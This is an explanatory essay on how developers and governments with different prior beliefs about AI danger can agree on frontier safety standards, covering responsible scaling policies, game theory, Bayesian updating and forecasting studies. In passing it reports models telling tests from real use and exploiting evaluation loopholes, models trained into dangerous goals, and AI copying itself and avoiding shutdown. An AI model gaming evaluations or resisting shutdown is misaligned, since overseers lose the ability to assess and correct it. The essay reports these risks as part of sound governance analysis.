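# Agreeing on AI safety standards when the parties start from different beliefs about the danger

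## Safety standards, prior beliefs and the question of timing

A frontier AI safety standard is a shared rule on what a developer must do or show before it trains or releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Most of these standards are voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, 12 companies in 2025 published or updated their own frameworks for managing frontier risks, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of this practice into law.

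The people who would have to agree on a common standard disagree about how dangerous the next models will be. Part of the disagreement exists because one side has evidence the other has not seen. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information, and sharing it would remove that part of the disagreement. The rest would remain, because two parties can read the same test result, trust the test equally, and still reach different estimates of the danger if they started from different ones. Can such parties rationally agree on one standard, and are they better off agreeing before or after more evidence arrives? Game theorists and bargaining theorists have studied both questions for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

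### A standard in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows concretely what a standard can contain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists four capability thresholds and sets out what every frontier developer ought to be able to show once its models cross each one. One threshold covers models that could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model crosses it should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That will probably require limits on the model's behavior that users cannot easily get around, or quick detection of misuse, along with precautions against theft. The standard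 for AI that automates research is far more demanding. The argument has to cover thieves backed by a leading state, malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, and the possibility that training has given the model dangerous goals of its own.

Rules like this have an if-then form. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a formula in which a given capability requires given protections, and the developer delays if those protections are not ready in time.

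Much depends on what counts as "strong". Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. A reviewer who thinks the danger is remote will probably accept an argument that a worried reviewer would reject, so the disagreement about danger can resurface during review even after everyone has signed the same text.

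Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations by itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the company's older policy presented some of the same measures as unilateral commitments, and that the new one keeps a shorter list of things the company will do whatever its competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

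The reasoning behind the change is roughly that the total risk from AI depends on all the developers together. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. A company that would lose money by stopping has an obvious motive to find this argument convincing, and Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. But other companies clearly face the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one of that year's calls for a means of slowing development, was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies and describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Huamani and Chan (2026)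 note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but are held back by competition with one another, a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China, and the prospect of record stock market offerings.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here each party can either follow the standard (*adopt* it) or not (*skip* it). Two simple games can describe the developer's hesitation, and they lead to quite different advice.

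In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by skipping the safety standard, whatever the other does, so both skip it, even though both would be better off if both adopted it. The name comes from a story about two prisoners that the mathematician Albert Tucker told in a lecture at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the view of Howard Raiffa, an early game theorist, that economists had probably known about the problem long before 1950. Raiffa also ran informal experiments in which neither coached nor uncoached subjects played the way the theory predicts. This is a reason to use the game to describe the parties' incentives, and to be careful about using it to predict what they will do.

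In an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, each party wants to adopt a standard if the other does and to skip it if the other skips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the story behind the name. Two hunters are after a stag and lose sight of each other. Neither can bring down the stag alone, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a whole hare, but knows she will get nothing if she keeps to the plan and her partner goes after a hare. Neither is tempted to cheat a partner who keeps to the plan, but each may doubt that her partner will keep to it.

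*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios article, calls the AI companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both are also true of a stag hunt, or assurance game. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that all the others had slowed: it would speed up and take the lead in a prisoner's dilemma, but slow down too in a stag hunt.

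One commitment in Anthropic's policy fits the assurance game, although the company does not use the term. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed those competitors' protections and to delay its own development until it can. A promise is weaker evidence than conduct. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds, which puts it in the position of the hunter who cannot see her partner.

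Joint adoption is *self-enforcing* in an assurance game, meaning that each party wants to keep the agreement as long as the others do, even without an outside penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the parties need an *enforced* agreement, in which an outside authority penalizes skipping the standard by more than a party would gain from it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 has no such authority behind it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump described it as morally binding. If the signatories are in an assurance game, a public signature could be most of what they need, since it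 gives each of them a reason to expect the others to comply. It adds little incentive to comply if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, beyond avoiding the embarrassment of a breach.

### Priors, and two ways to disagree

A *prior* is the probability that a party assigns to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability it assigns afterwards. Both terms are relative to that evidence, so the posterior after one test becomes the prior for the next.

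Much of economic theory assumes a *common prior*: all parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Suppose that a developer and a regulator both began by assigning some danger a probability of 0.3, and that the developer has since run an experiment the regulator doesn't know about. Their estimates now differ, but only because of the experiment, and the developer can close the gap by sharing the results. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a stronger result. Two people with the same priors cannot have different posteriors (updated probabilities) for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

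Parties have *disputed priors* when their starting probabilities differ and they know it. The technical literature calls such priors "non-common" or "heterogeneous". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on some harms, such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities, as robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis. Without a long record of earlier cases, people base their starting probabilities on general views about technology, institutions and how often experts' fears come true. Those views differ, so disputed priors are to be expected in AI.

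### Parties X and Y

In a hypothetical example, X and Y are two companies or two governments. X gives a probability of 0.6 that the next generation of AI will be dangerous without the standard, and Y gives 0.2. They have shared all their evidence and still disagree, so their dispute is about priors.

X and Y agree that a forthcoming test will sound an alarm with probability 0.8 if the next generation is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. Some imperfection is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

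Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns each prior into a posterior. Take the probability that the next generation is dangerous *and* the alarm sounds, then divide it by the probability that the alarm sounds at all. With a prior of p, the posterior after an alarm is

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

In 100 imagined worlds that match X's beliefs, the next generation is dangerous in 60, and the alarm sounds in 48 of those. It is harmless in the other 40, and the alarm sounds in 8 of those. So 48 of the 56 alarms are real, and after an alarm X puts the probability of danger at 48/56, or 0.86. In 100 worlds that match Y's beliefs, 20 are dangerous and produce 16 alarms, while 80 are harmless and also produce 16. Half of these alarms are real, so Y puts the probability at 0.50. After a clean result, X's probability is 0.27, because 12 of the 44 worlds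 with clean results are dangerous. Y's is 0.06, because only 4 of 68 are.

| Party | Probability of danger before the test | Probability that the alarm will sound | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Both parties revise their estimates of the danger in the same direction when they see the same evidence, and their estimates get closer but still differ. Before the test, X thinks an alarm is slightly more likely than not, while Y puts the chance of a clean result at about two in three.

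### Before the test or after it

The parties must decide whether to agree on the safety standard before or after the test. Policymakers face a version of this question that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

A safety standard can come too early or too late. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as grounds for stronger safeguards. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for them. But nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) after its release, so any standard set later comes too late for that model.

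Waiting for the test can create agreement between X and Y or destroy it. Suppose that each wants the standard whenever its own probability of danger is above a shared cut-off, which depends on what each outcome is worth to them. If the cut-off is 0.4, X wants the standard before the test and Y does not. After an alarm both want it, and after a clean result neither does, so they agree either way even though their estimates still differ. If the cut-off is 0.1, both would rather have the standard before the test than go without it for good, but after a clean result only X still wants it.

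X and Y may answer the timing question differently solely because their priors differ, even if both reason well. Suppose they can either agree now on a standard that stays in place whatever the test shows, or wait and adopt it only if the alarm sounds, and that no harm happens during the wait. For X, agreeing now carries a 0.40 chance that the standard turns out to be needless. Waiting cuts that to 0.08, the chance of a false alarm, but adds a 0.12 chance that the danger is real, the test misses it and nobody follows the standard. For Y, waiting cuts the chance of a needless standard from 0.80 to 0.16 and adds only a 0.04 chance of a missed danger. Y therefore gets twice as large a reduction in the chance of a needless standard as X does, with a third of the added risk. If both apply the same rule to the same test and consider a missed danger, for example, ten times as bad as a needless standard,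 X should want to agree now and Y should want to wait.

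## Disagreements that survive shared evidence

X and Y have shared all their evidence and still disagree. Real developers and governments can rarely be sure they have shared everything. If some evidence is still unshared, more disclosure may bring them together, but otherwise they need a standard they can both accept while disagreeing. The natural starting point for working out which situation they are in is a theorem about when disagreement is impossible.

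### The agreement theorem

By Aumann's agreement theorem, if two people have a common prior, both update it by Bayes' rule, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if they are based on quite different observations.

The proof starts with E, the most specific fact that is common knowledge between the two people. E leaves open several possibilities about what the first person has observed. Her posterior for the claim must be the same in all of them, say 0.7, or it would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the claim given E is an average of these posteriors, so it is also 0.7. If the second person's posterior were 0.4, the same argument would make that prior probability 0.4. But the two people share a prior, so the probability cannot be both 0.7 and 0.4.

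The premise of common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's probability. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in states 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4. Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. Suppose the state is 1. Ann gives the claim a probability of 1/2, as she would for either pair. Bob has ruled out only state 4, so he gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's probability. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and the two can go on disagreeing.

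The disagreement disappears if they tell each other their probabilities, even if neither describes any evidence. Once Bob announces 1/3, they both know that the state is not 4. If the state were 3, Ann would now give the claim a probability of zero. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Bob can rule out state 3, and he moves to 1/2. Aumann concludes that people who share a prior and keep exchanging their posteriors will revise them until they match.

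If a developer and a regulator announce their estimates, believe each other and still disagree, then either their priors therefore differ or at least one of them is not updating by Bayes' rule, or both. They may also disagree because they don't believe each other's estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that whatever makes it hard to share data can make it equally hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. For example, a company that profits from a low estimate of the danger may have a reason both to withhold data and to understate its own estimate.

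### Should everyone start from the same prior?

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes the common prior assumption as one mathematically rigorous answer to how "reasonable and honest individuals come to disagree", namely that they have seen different things. John Harsanyi, who founded the modern theory of games with private information in the 1960s, gave the main argument for the assumption. As Aumann reports it, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

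Economists also like the assumption of common priors because it limits the results a theorist can derive. Hellman (2013), in *Almost Common Priors*, quotes the complaint that differing priors are "capable of generating virtually any outcome". If so, a model that allows them can't predict anything, because it could explain any outcome.

Aumann wrote that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He did not think this settled the question, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

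Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), disputes the claim that rationality requires a common prior. The usual axioms of rational choice require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change consistently. They do not determine the prior, just as they do not determine tastes, which economists readily allow to differ. Shared experience might still bring priors closer, but there is little of it to draw on for future AI.

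In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul questions what a common prior refers to. In many models, the parties have always had private information. To describe what they believe now, the theorist invents an earlier time when they had none, and it is unclear why their beliefs at that imaginary time should coincide.

Hellman traces a partial answer to Gul to Morris and others. In a finite model, the parties have a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to profit. This test uses only present beliefs, and X and Y fail it. If Y charges X $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next generation is dangerous, X thinks the ticket is worth $60 and Y thinks it is worth $20, so each expects to gain $20.

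For AI, the objections to Harsanyi's argument seem stronger than the argument itself. It covers people with identical histories, which no two parties to a negotiation have. His defenders can reply that a lifetime of experience is also information, so a safety researcher and a chip executive differ only in what they have seen. That may be true, but neither can pass that experience on to the other in a negotiation, so it has the same effect there as a different prior.

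### How far apart disputed priors can keep people

Giving up the common prior does not mean that anything goes. Hellman measures how far two people are from having one. List the probability that each gives to every possible state of the world, add up the differences and halve the total. (If several priors could have produced someone's present beliefs, use the ones that bring the two people closest together.) Call the result δ. If their probabilities q₁ and q₂ for a claim are common knowledge, then

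|q₁ − q₂| ≤ δ.

Aumann's theorem is the case where δ is zero. X and Y differ by 0.4 on both "dangerous" and "harmless", so δ is 0.4, and before the test they are as far apart as the bound allows.

The "closest together" clause matters because priors that once differed need not produce a disagreement now. In one of Hellman's examples, two players begin with different priors over eight states. After each learns more, both treat the remaining states as equally likely. They would hold the same beliefs if both had started from a uniform prior, so they cannot have a common-knowledge disagreement.

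Hellman also proves that δ never grows as people learn more, and that a limited number of steps of learning brings it down to zero however far apart they started. These results are less encouraging than they sound, because if the only states are "dangerous" and "harmless", the single step needed consists of one party finding out which is true. The result that δ never grows is also about disagreements that would hold whatever the parties learned, so they can still move further apart after a particular piece of news. Suppose two governments agree about almost everything, and both give a 1% chance to an AI copying itself across the internet beyond anyone's control. One thinks disaster would follow with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. Their δ is only 0.008, but if the AI does copy itself, their estimates of the chance of disaster will be 80 percentage points apart when they most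 need to agree.

### What the AI dispute is about

The parties to an AI safety standard can disagree about how capable AI will become and when, how dangerous a given capability is, and how much safety measures cost. The same evidence can change someone's view on one of these questions a lot and on another only a little. For example, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved him strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after that, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

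Some disagreements are about definitions or values rather than probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A test result bears on the factual and causal premises, but it cannot settle a moral question such as how many years of medical progress a 1% lower chance of catastrophe is worth.

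In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study to find out why people who are worried about AI and people who are skeptical disagree about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes the study. The institute recruited 11 worried participants and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The worried participants were domain experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

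Worried participants began with a median estimate of a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and skeptics began with 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI, meaning AI better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, would arrive by 2100. The median skeptic put the chance at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%, so this question explained little of the gap. They differed on what would follow and how fast. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups were close on the chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, a category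 that also includes large falls in population or well-being. The worried group put it at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the institute's measure, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap. Skeptics would take such a finding seriously because it would be a demonstration rather than an argument, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Otherwise the two groups wanted different evidence. The worried group's top cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' were about lethal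 technologies and AI visibly seeking power.

Disagreement among AI experts may come partly from differences in what they know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, mostly authors at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. The respondents fell into two clusters. Those in one see AI as a tool that people can control and can always turn off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. The clusters also differed in their knowledge of AI safety concepts. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, or had only heard of it. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI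 that outperforms its supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field also provides one of the few figures on the perceived downsides of safety work. Only 17% of respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time, and people in industry agreed less than academics did. But the question was about safety work in general, and somebody can approve of safety research and still think that a six-month delay would be ruinous.

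### Different priors, or evidence that nobody has passed on?

Field leans towards explaining the disagreement by missing information. Skeptics who do not know the safety literature may be skeptical partly because they have never met its arguments. But the correlations are modest (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated), and they could arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also contained few safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship program. Field's own experiment is further evidence against the explanation, though weak, because respondents read for only five minutes. Each read one of four short texts, chosen at random, ranging from Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem to a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Their views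 barely moved, and the data could not show that any of the texts had a real effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project used a much stronger one and got about the same result. Its participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Differing priors seem to fit their descriptions better. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to resemble those of earlier technologies, likewise write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

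Disagreement may also persist because people look for confirmation of what they already believe. The 2023 project followed up a larger tournament in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists spent four months discussing several threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in that tournament either. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less so if the participants were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

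Forecasts alone cannot decide between these explanations. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers finite models in which people have different priors but agree on what is possible. He proves that for any finite number of levels of belief, some other model with a common prior matches everyone's beliefs at all of those levels. The first level is what each person thinks, the second is what each thinks the others think, and so on. So a survey of people's forecasts, and even of their forecasts of one another's forecasts, is compatible with a common prior and some very unusual private information.

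The disagreement probably comes partly from unshared evidence and partly from motivated reasoning, with a large remainder that behaves like a difference in priors. A negotiator may not need to know the proportions. If someone's estimate is still about a tenth of a percent after 80 hours of argument with a well-informed opponent, a standard that depends on that person agreeing with the other side is unlikely to work soon.

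### When the same evidence brings people together

Events might reduce disagreement more than argument did. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result that supports this hope in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If two people agree about which events have probability zero, and both watch the same endless stream of evidence, then each is certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually become almost identical.

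In X and Y's test, an alarm is four times as likely if the next generation is dangerous than if it isn't (0.8 against 0.2), so each alarm multiplies a party's odds of danger by four. X starts with odds of 3 to 2 and Y with odds of 1 to 4. If the test runs twice, with independent errors, and sounds the alarm both times, the odds become 24 to 1 and 4 to 1, which are probabilities of 0.96 and 0.80. Three alarms give 0.99 and 0.94. X's odds are always six times Y's, but the gap between their probabilities shrinks as both approach certainty. One alarm and one clean result cancel out and return the parties to their starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, however carefully they study the results.

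Blackwell and Dubins don't specify how long convergence takes, and it can seem to be failing for a long time. Suppose the two groups from 2023 had taken X and Y's test, starting from their final medians of 20% and 0.12%. (The institute made no such calculation.) One alarm would raise those estimates to 50% and about 0.5%, widening the gap from 20 points to almost 50 even though both groups read the evidence in the same way. The skeptics would need five alarms in a row to pass 50%. The worried group would have passed 90% at the third alarm, and would presumably have wanted the standard long before the skeptics did.

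AI also fits the theorem's assumptions badly. The theorem assumes a long stream of evidence about one fixed question, but each new generation of models raises its own question about danger. An existential catastrophe would settle the disagreement, but too late for anyone to use the answer.

### When people disagree about what the evidence means

X and Y agreed on the test's error rates. If they hadn't, even unlimited evidence might not have led them to the same belief. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who see the same infinite sequence of signals but are unsure how the signals relate to the truth. It shows that a tiny amount of this uncertainty can leave the two with substantially different beliefs forever. Whether it does depends on the form of the uncertainty, particularly on how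 seriously people take the possibility that the signals behave very differently from what they expect.

In the extreme case, Y thinks the test is worthless because an alarm is equally likely whether or not the next generation is dangerous, so Y stays at 0.20 after any number of alarms. A milder doubt has a similar effect. Suppose Y thinks there is a one-half chance that the test works as X says, and a one-half chance that it is oversensitive and sounds the alarm 80% of the time even for harmless models.

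| Evidence | X | Y, trusting the test | Y, half suspecting that it is oversensitive | Y, thinking it worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One alarm | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Two alarms | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Five alarms | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Y, who is suspicious of the test, never puts the probability that the models are dangerous above one in three. After a long run in which four out of five tests raise an alarm, X is nearly certain that the models are dangerous, while Y thinks it twice as likely that they are harmless and the test is faulty. Yet they agree exactly on what to expect from the next test. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which shows that predictions of future evidence converge. The theorem does not guarantee agreement on a hidden fact that the evidence cannot determine.

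Repeating the same test will not help a party that suspects it of raising false alarms. Running it on models that both parties already accept as harmless would help, because that measures the false alarm rate directly. Doubts about a test can also keep a party's estimate of the danger high. The International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which gives a worried party a reason to discount clean results, and that party may be right to do so.

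Real evidence about AI often leaves room for disagreement. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic had it redact from the October assessment "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

### The record up to December 2026

Forecasters have had several years of surprising evidence about AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054.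 Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. Todd also credits most forecasters with correctly expecting no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

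These results should have shifted opinion about capabilities, and to some extent they have. Todd began forecasting faster progress by the end of 2025. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a quicker change. Earlier in the year Patel, a well-known AI podcast host, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, after three months of debates and of watching AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. So the evidence can change people's views substantially when they think it bears on the question.

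Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a reader's comment on an earlier essay. The reader, who uses AI at work every day, wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all." Their evidence may differ, since Patel and the reader see different uses of AI. They may also disagree about whether much can be inferred about ordinary work from success in mathematics.

METR's latest measurements bear on that second possibility. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended these measurements to much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had the horizon doubling every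 four months, and the update shows that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR also tested work that calls for judgment by having models design new AI evaluations. Its staff scored them and considered none useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Somebody who expects checkable skills to carry over to judgment can read these results as a sign that superhuman researchers are close, while somebody who doubts it can read them as confirmation that they are not. The doubter is in the same position as the suspicious Y, but distrusts the benchmark rather than the alarm.

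Evidence about capabilities has done even less to settle the dispute about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. That result alone should have shifted a neutral observer's odds towards the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of almost four. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk. The results so far do not show whose estimate of the danger to trust, and the next large batch of answers is not due until 2030. Until then, each side may expect new evidence to prove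 it right, which gives it a reason to delay agreement.

The remaining disagreement about timing can be quite small. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel brought together Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. A single alarm moves Y about that far in the running example, from 0.20 to 0.50. Both thought either figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan, so they could agree on that without first settling who was right.

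## How beliefs about danger decide which game is being played

Two people can agree that the world needs a plan for dangerous AI and still differ in whether they would follow one. A party's choice depends on how likely it thinks danger is and how much it values each outcome. So far we have specified the probabilities X and Y assign to danger, but not their payoffs.

### One table, two games

Suppose that if both parties follow the standard, each loses 1 from delay and safeguards. If at least one party skips it and the next generation is dangerous, both lose 10. A party that skips alone gains 2 by getting ahead, and a party that follows alone loses 2 from its safeguards and the ground it loses, both in addition to any loss from danger. The numbers are hypothetical, and only their relative sizes matter.

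A party that gives danger a probability of p expects to lose 10p whenever anyone skips. By its own estimate, its payoffs are:

| | The other party adopts | The other party skips |
|---|---|---|
| **It adopts** | −1 | −2 − 10p |
| **It skips** | 2 − 10p | −10p |

The party prefers joint adoption (−1) to joint skipping (−10p) if p is above 0.1, but it may still not keep to the standard. If the other party adopts, adopting is better only if −1 is greater than 2 − 10p, which requires p to be above 0.3. If the other party skips, both payoffs include −10p, so skipping is better by 2 whatever the party believes about the danger.

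| Probability of danger | Does the party want joint adoption? | Will it adopt if the other does? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | No | No | Deadlock |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | No | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Assurance game |

In a *deadlock* game, each player prefers both skipping safety to both being safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has such payoffs in each round of its race, where two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better for both when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

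X and Y face the same table but fill it in differently:

| Outcome | X's payoff, by X's estimate (p = 0.6) | Y's payoff, by Y's estimate (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | −1 | −1 |
| The party adopts alone | −8 | −4 |
| The party skips alone | −4 | 0 |
| Both skip | −6 | −2 |

X is in an assurance game and would keep the agreement if Y did, but Y is in a prisoner's dilemma and will skip either way. X knows Y's probability and can predict this, so X skips too. By their own estimates, X ends up with −6 and Y with −2, although both would have preferred the −1 of joint adoption.

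A penalty for skipping could hold Y to the standard. Y gains 1 by skipping when the other party adopts, so the penalty has to be at least 1 (at exactly 1, Y is indifferent). For any party whose p is below 0.3, the minimum penalty is 3 − 10p, so the least worried party determines how strict enforcement has to be. A penalty between 1 and 2 makes joint adoption stable, but each party would still skip if it expected the other to. Above 2, both parties adopt regardless of what they expect the other to do.

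X has good reason to accept such a penalty, since X would gain 5 from joint adoption and doesn't expect to incur it. X could also offer Y slightly more than 1 in return for adopting, and both would do better than if they both skipped. Y might also change its mind about the danger. A single alarm would raise Y's estimate of the danger to 0.50, which is well within the range for an assurance game.

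### What the table assumes

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes a similar table. Each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and exposes both players to expected damage r. If the damage from two such projects adds up, then at r = 1/4 both players start and are better off for it, at r = 3/4 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 3/2 each refrains whatever the other does. If two projects do no more damage than one, r = 3/2 produces a stag hunt instead. Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbors in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Either would give up candles if living there alone. But if one neighbor lights candles anyway, the other might as well light some too, because the whole house will already burn down if it is flammable.

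X's response to Y depends on the same assumption in the payoffs above, that a single skipper causes all the damage. If a second skipper added another 10, X would expect −12 from joining Y in skipping and −8 from holding out, so X would adopt alone. Y would then skip and keep its gain of 2, while X, the more worried party, would do all the safety work.

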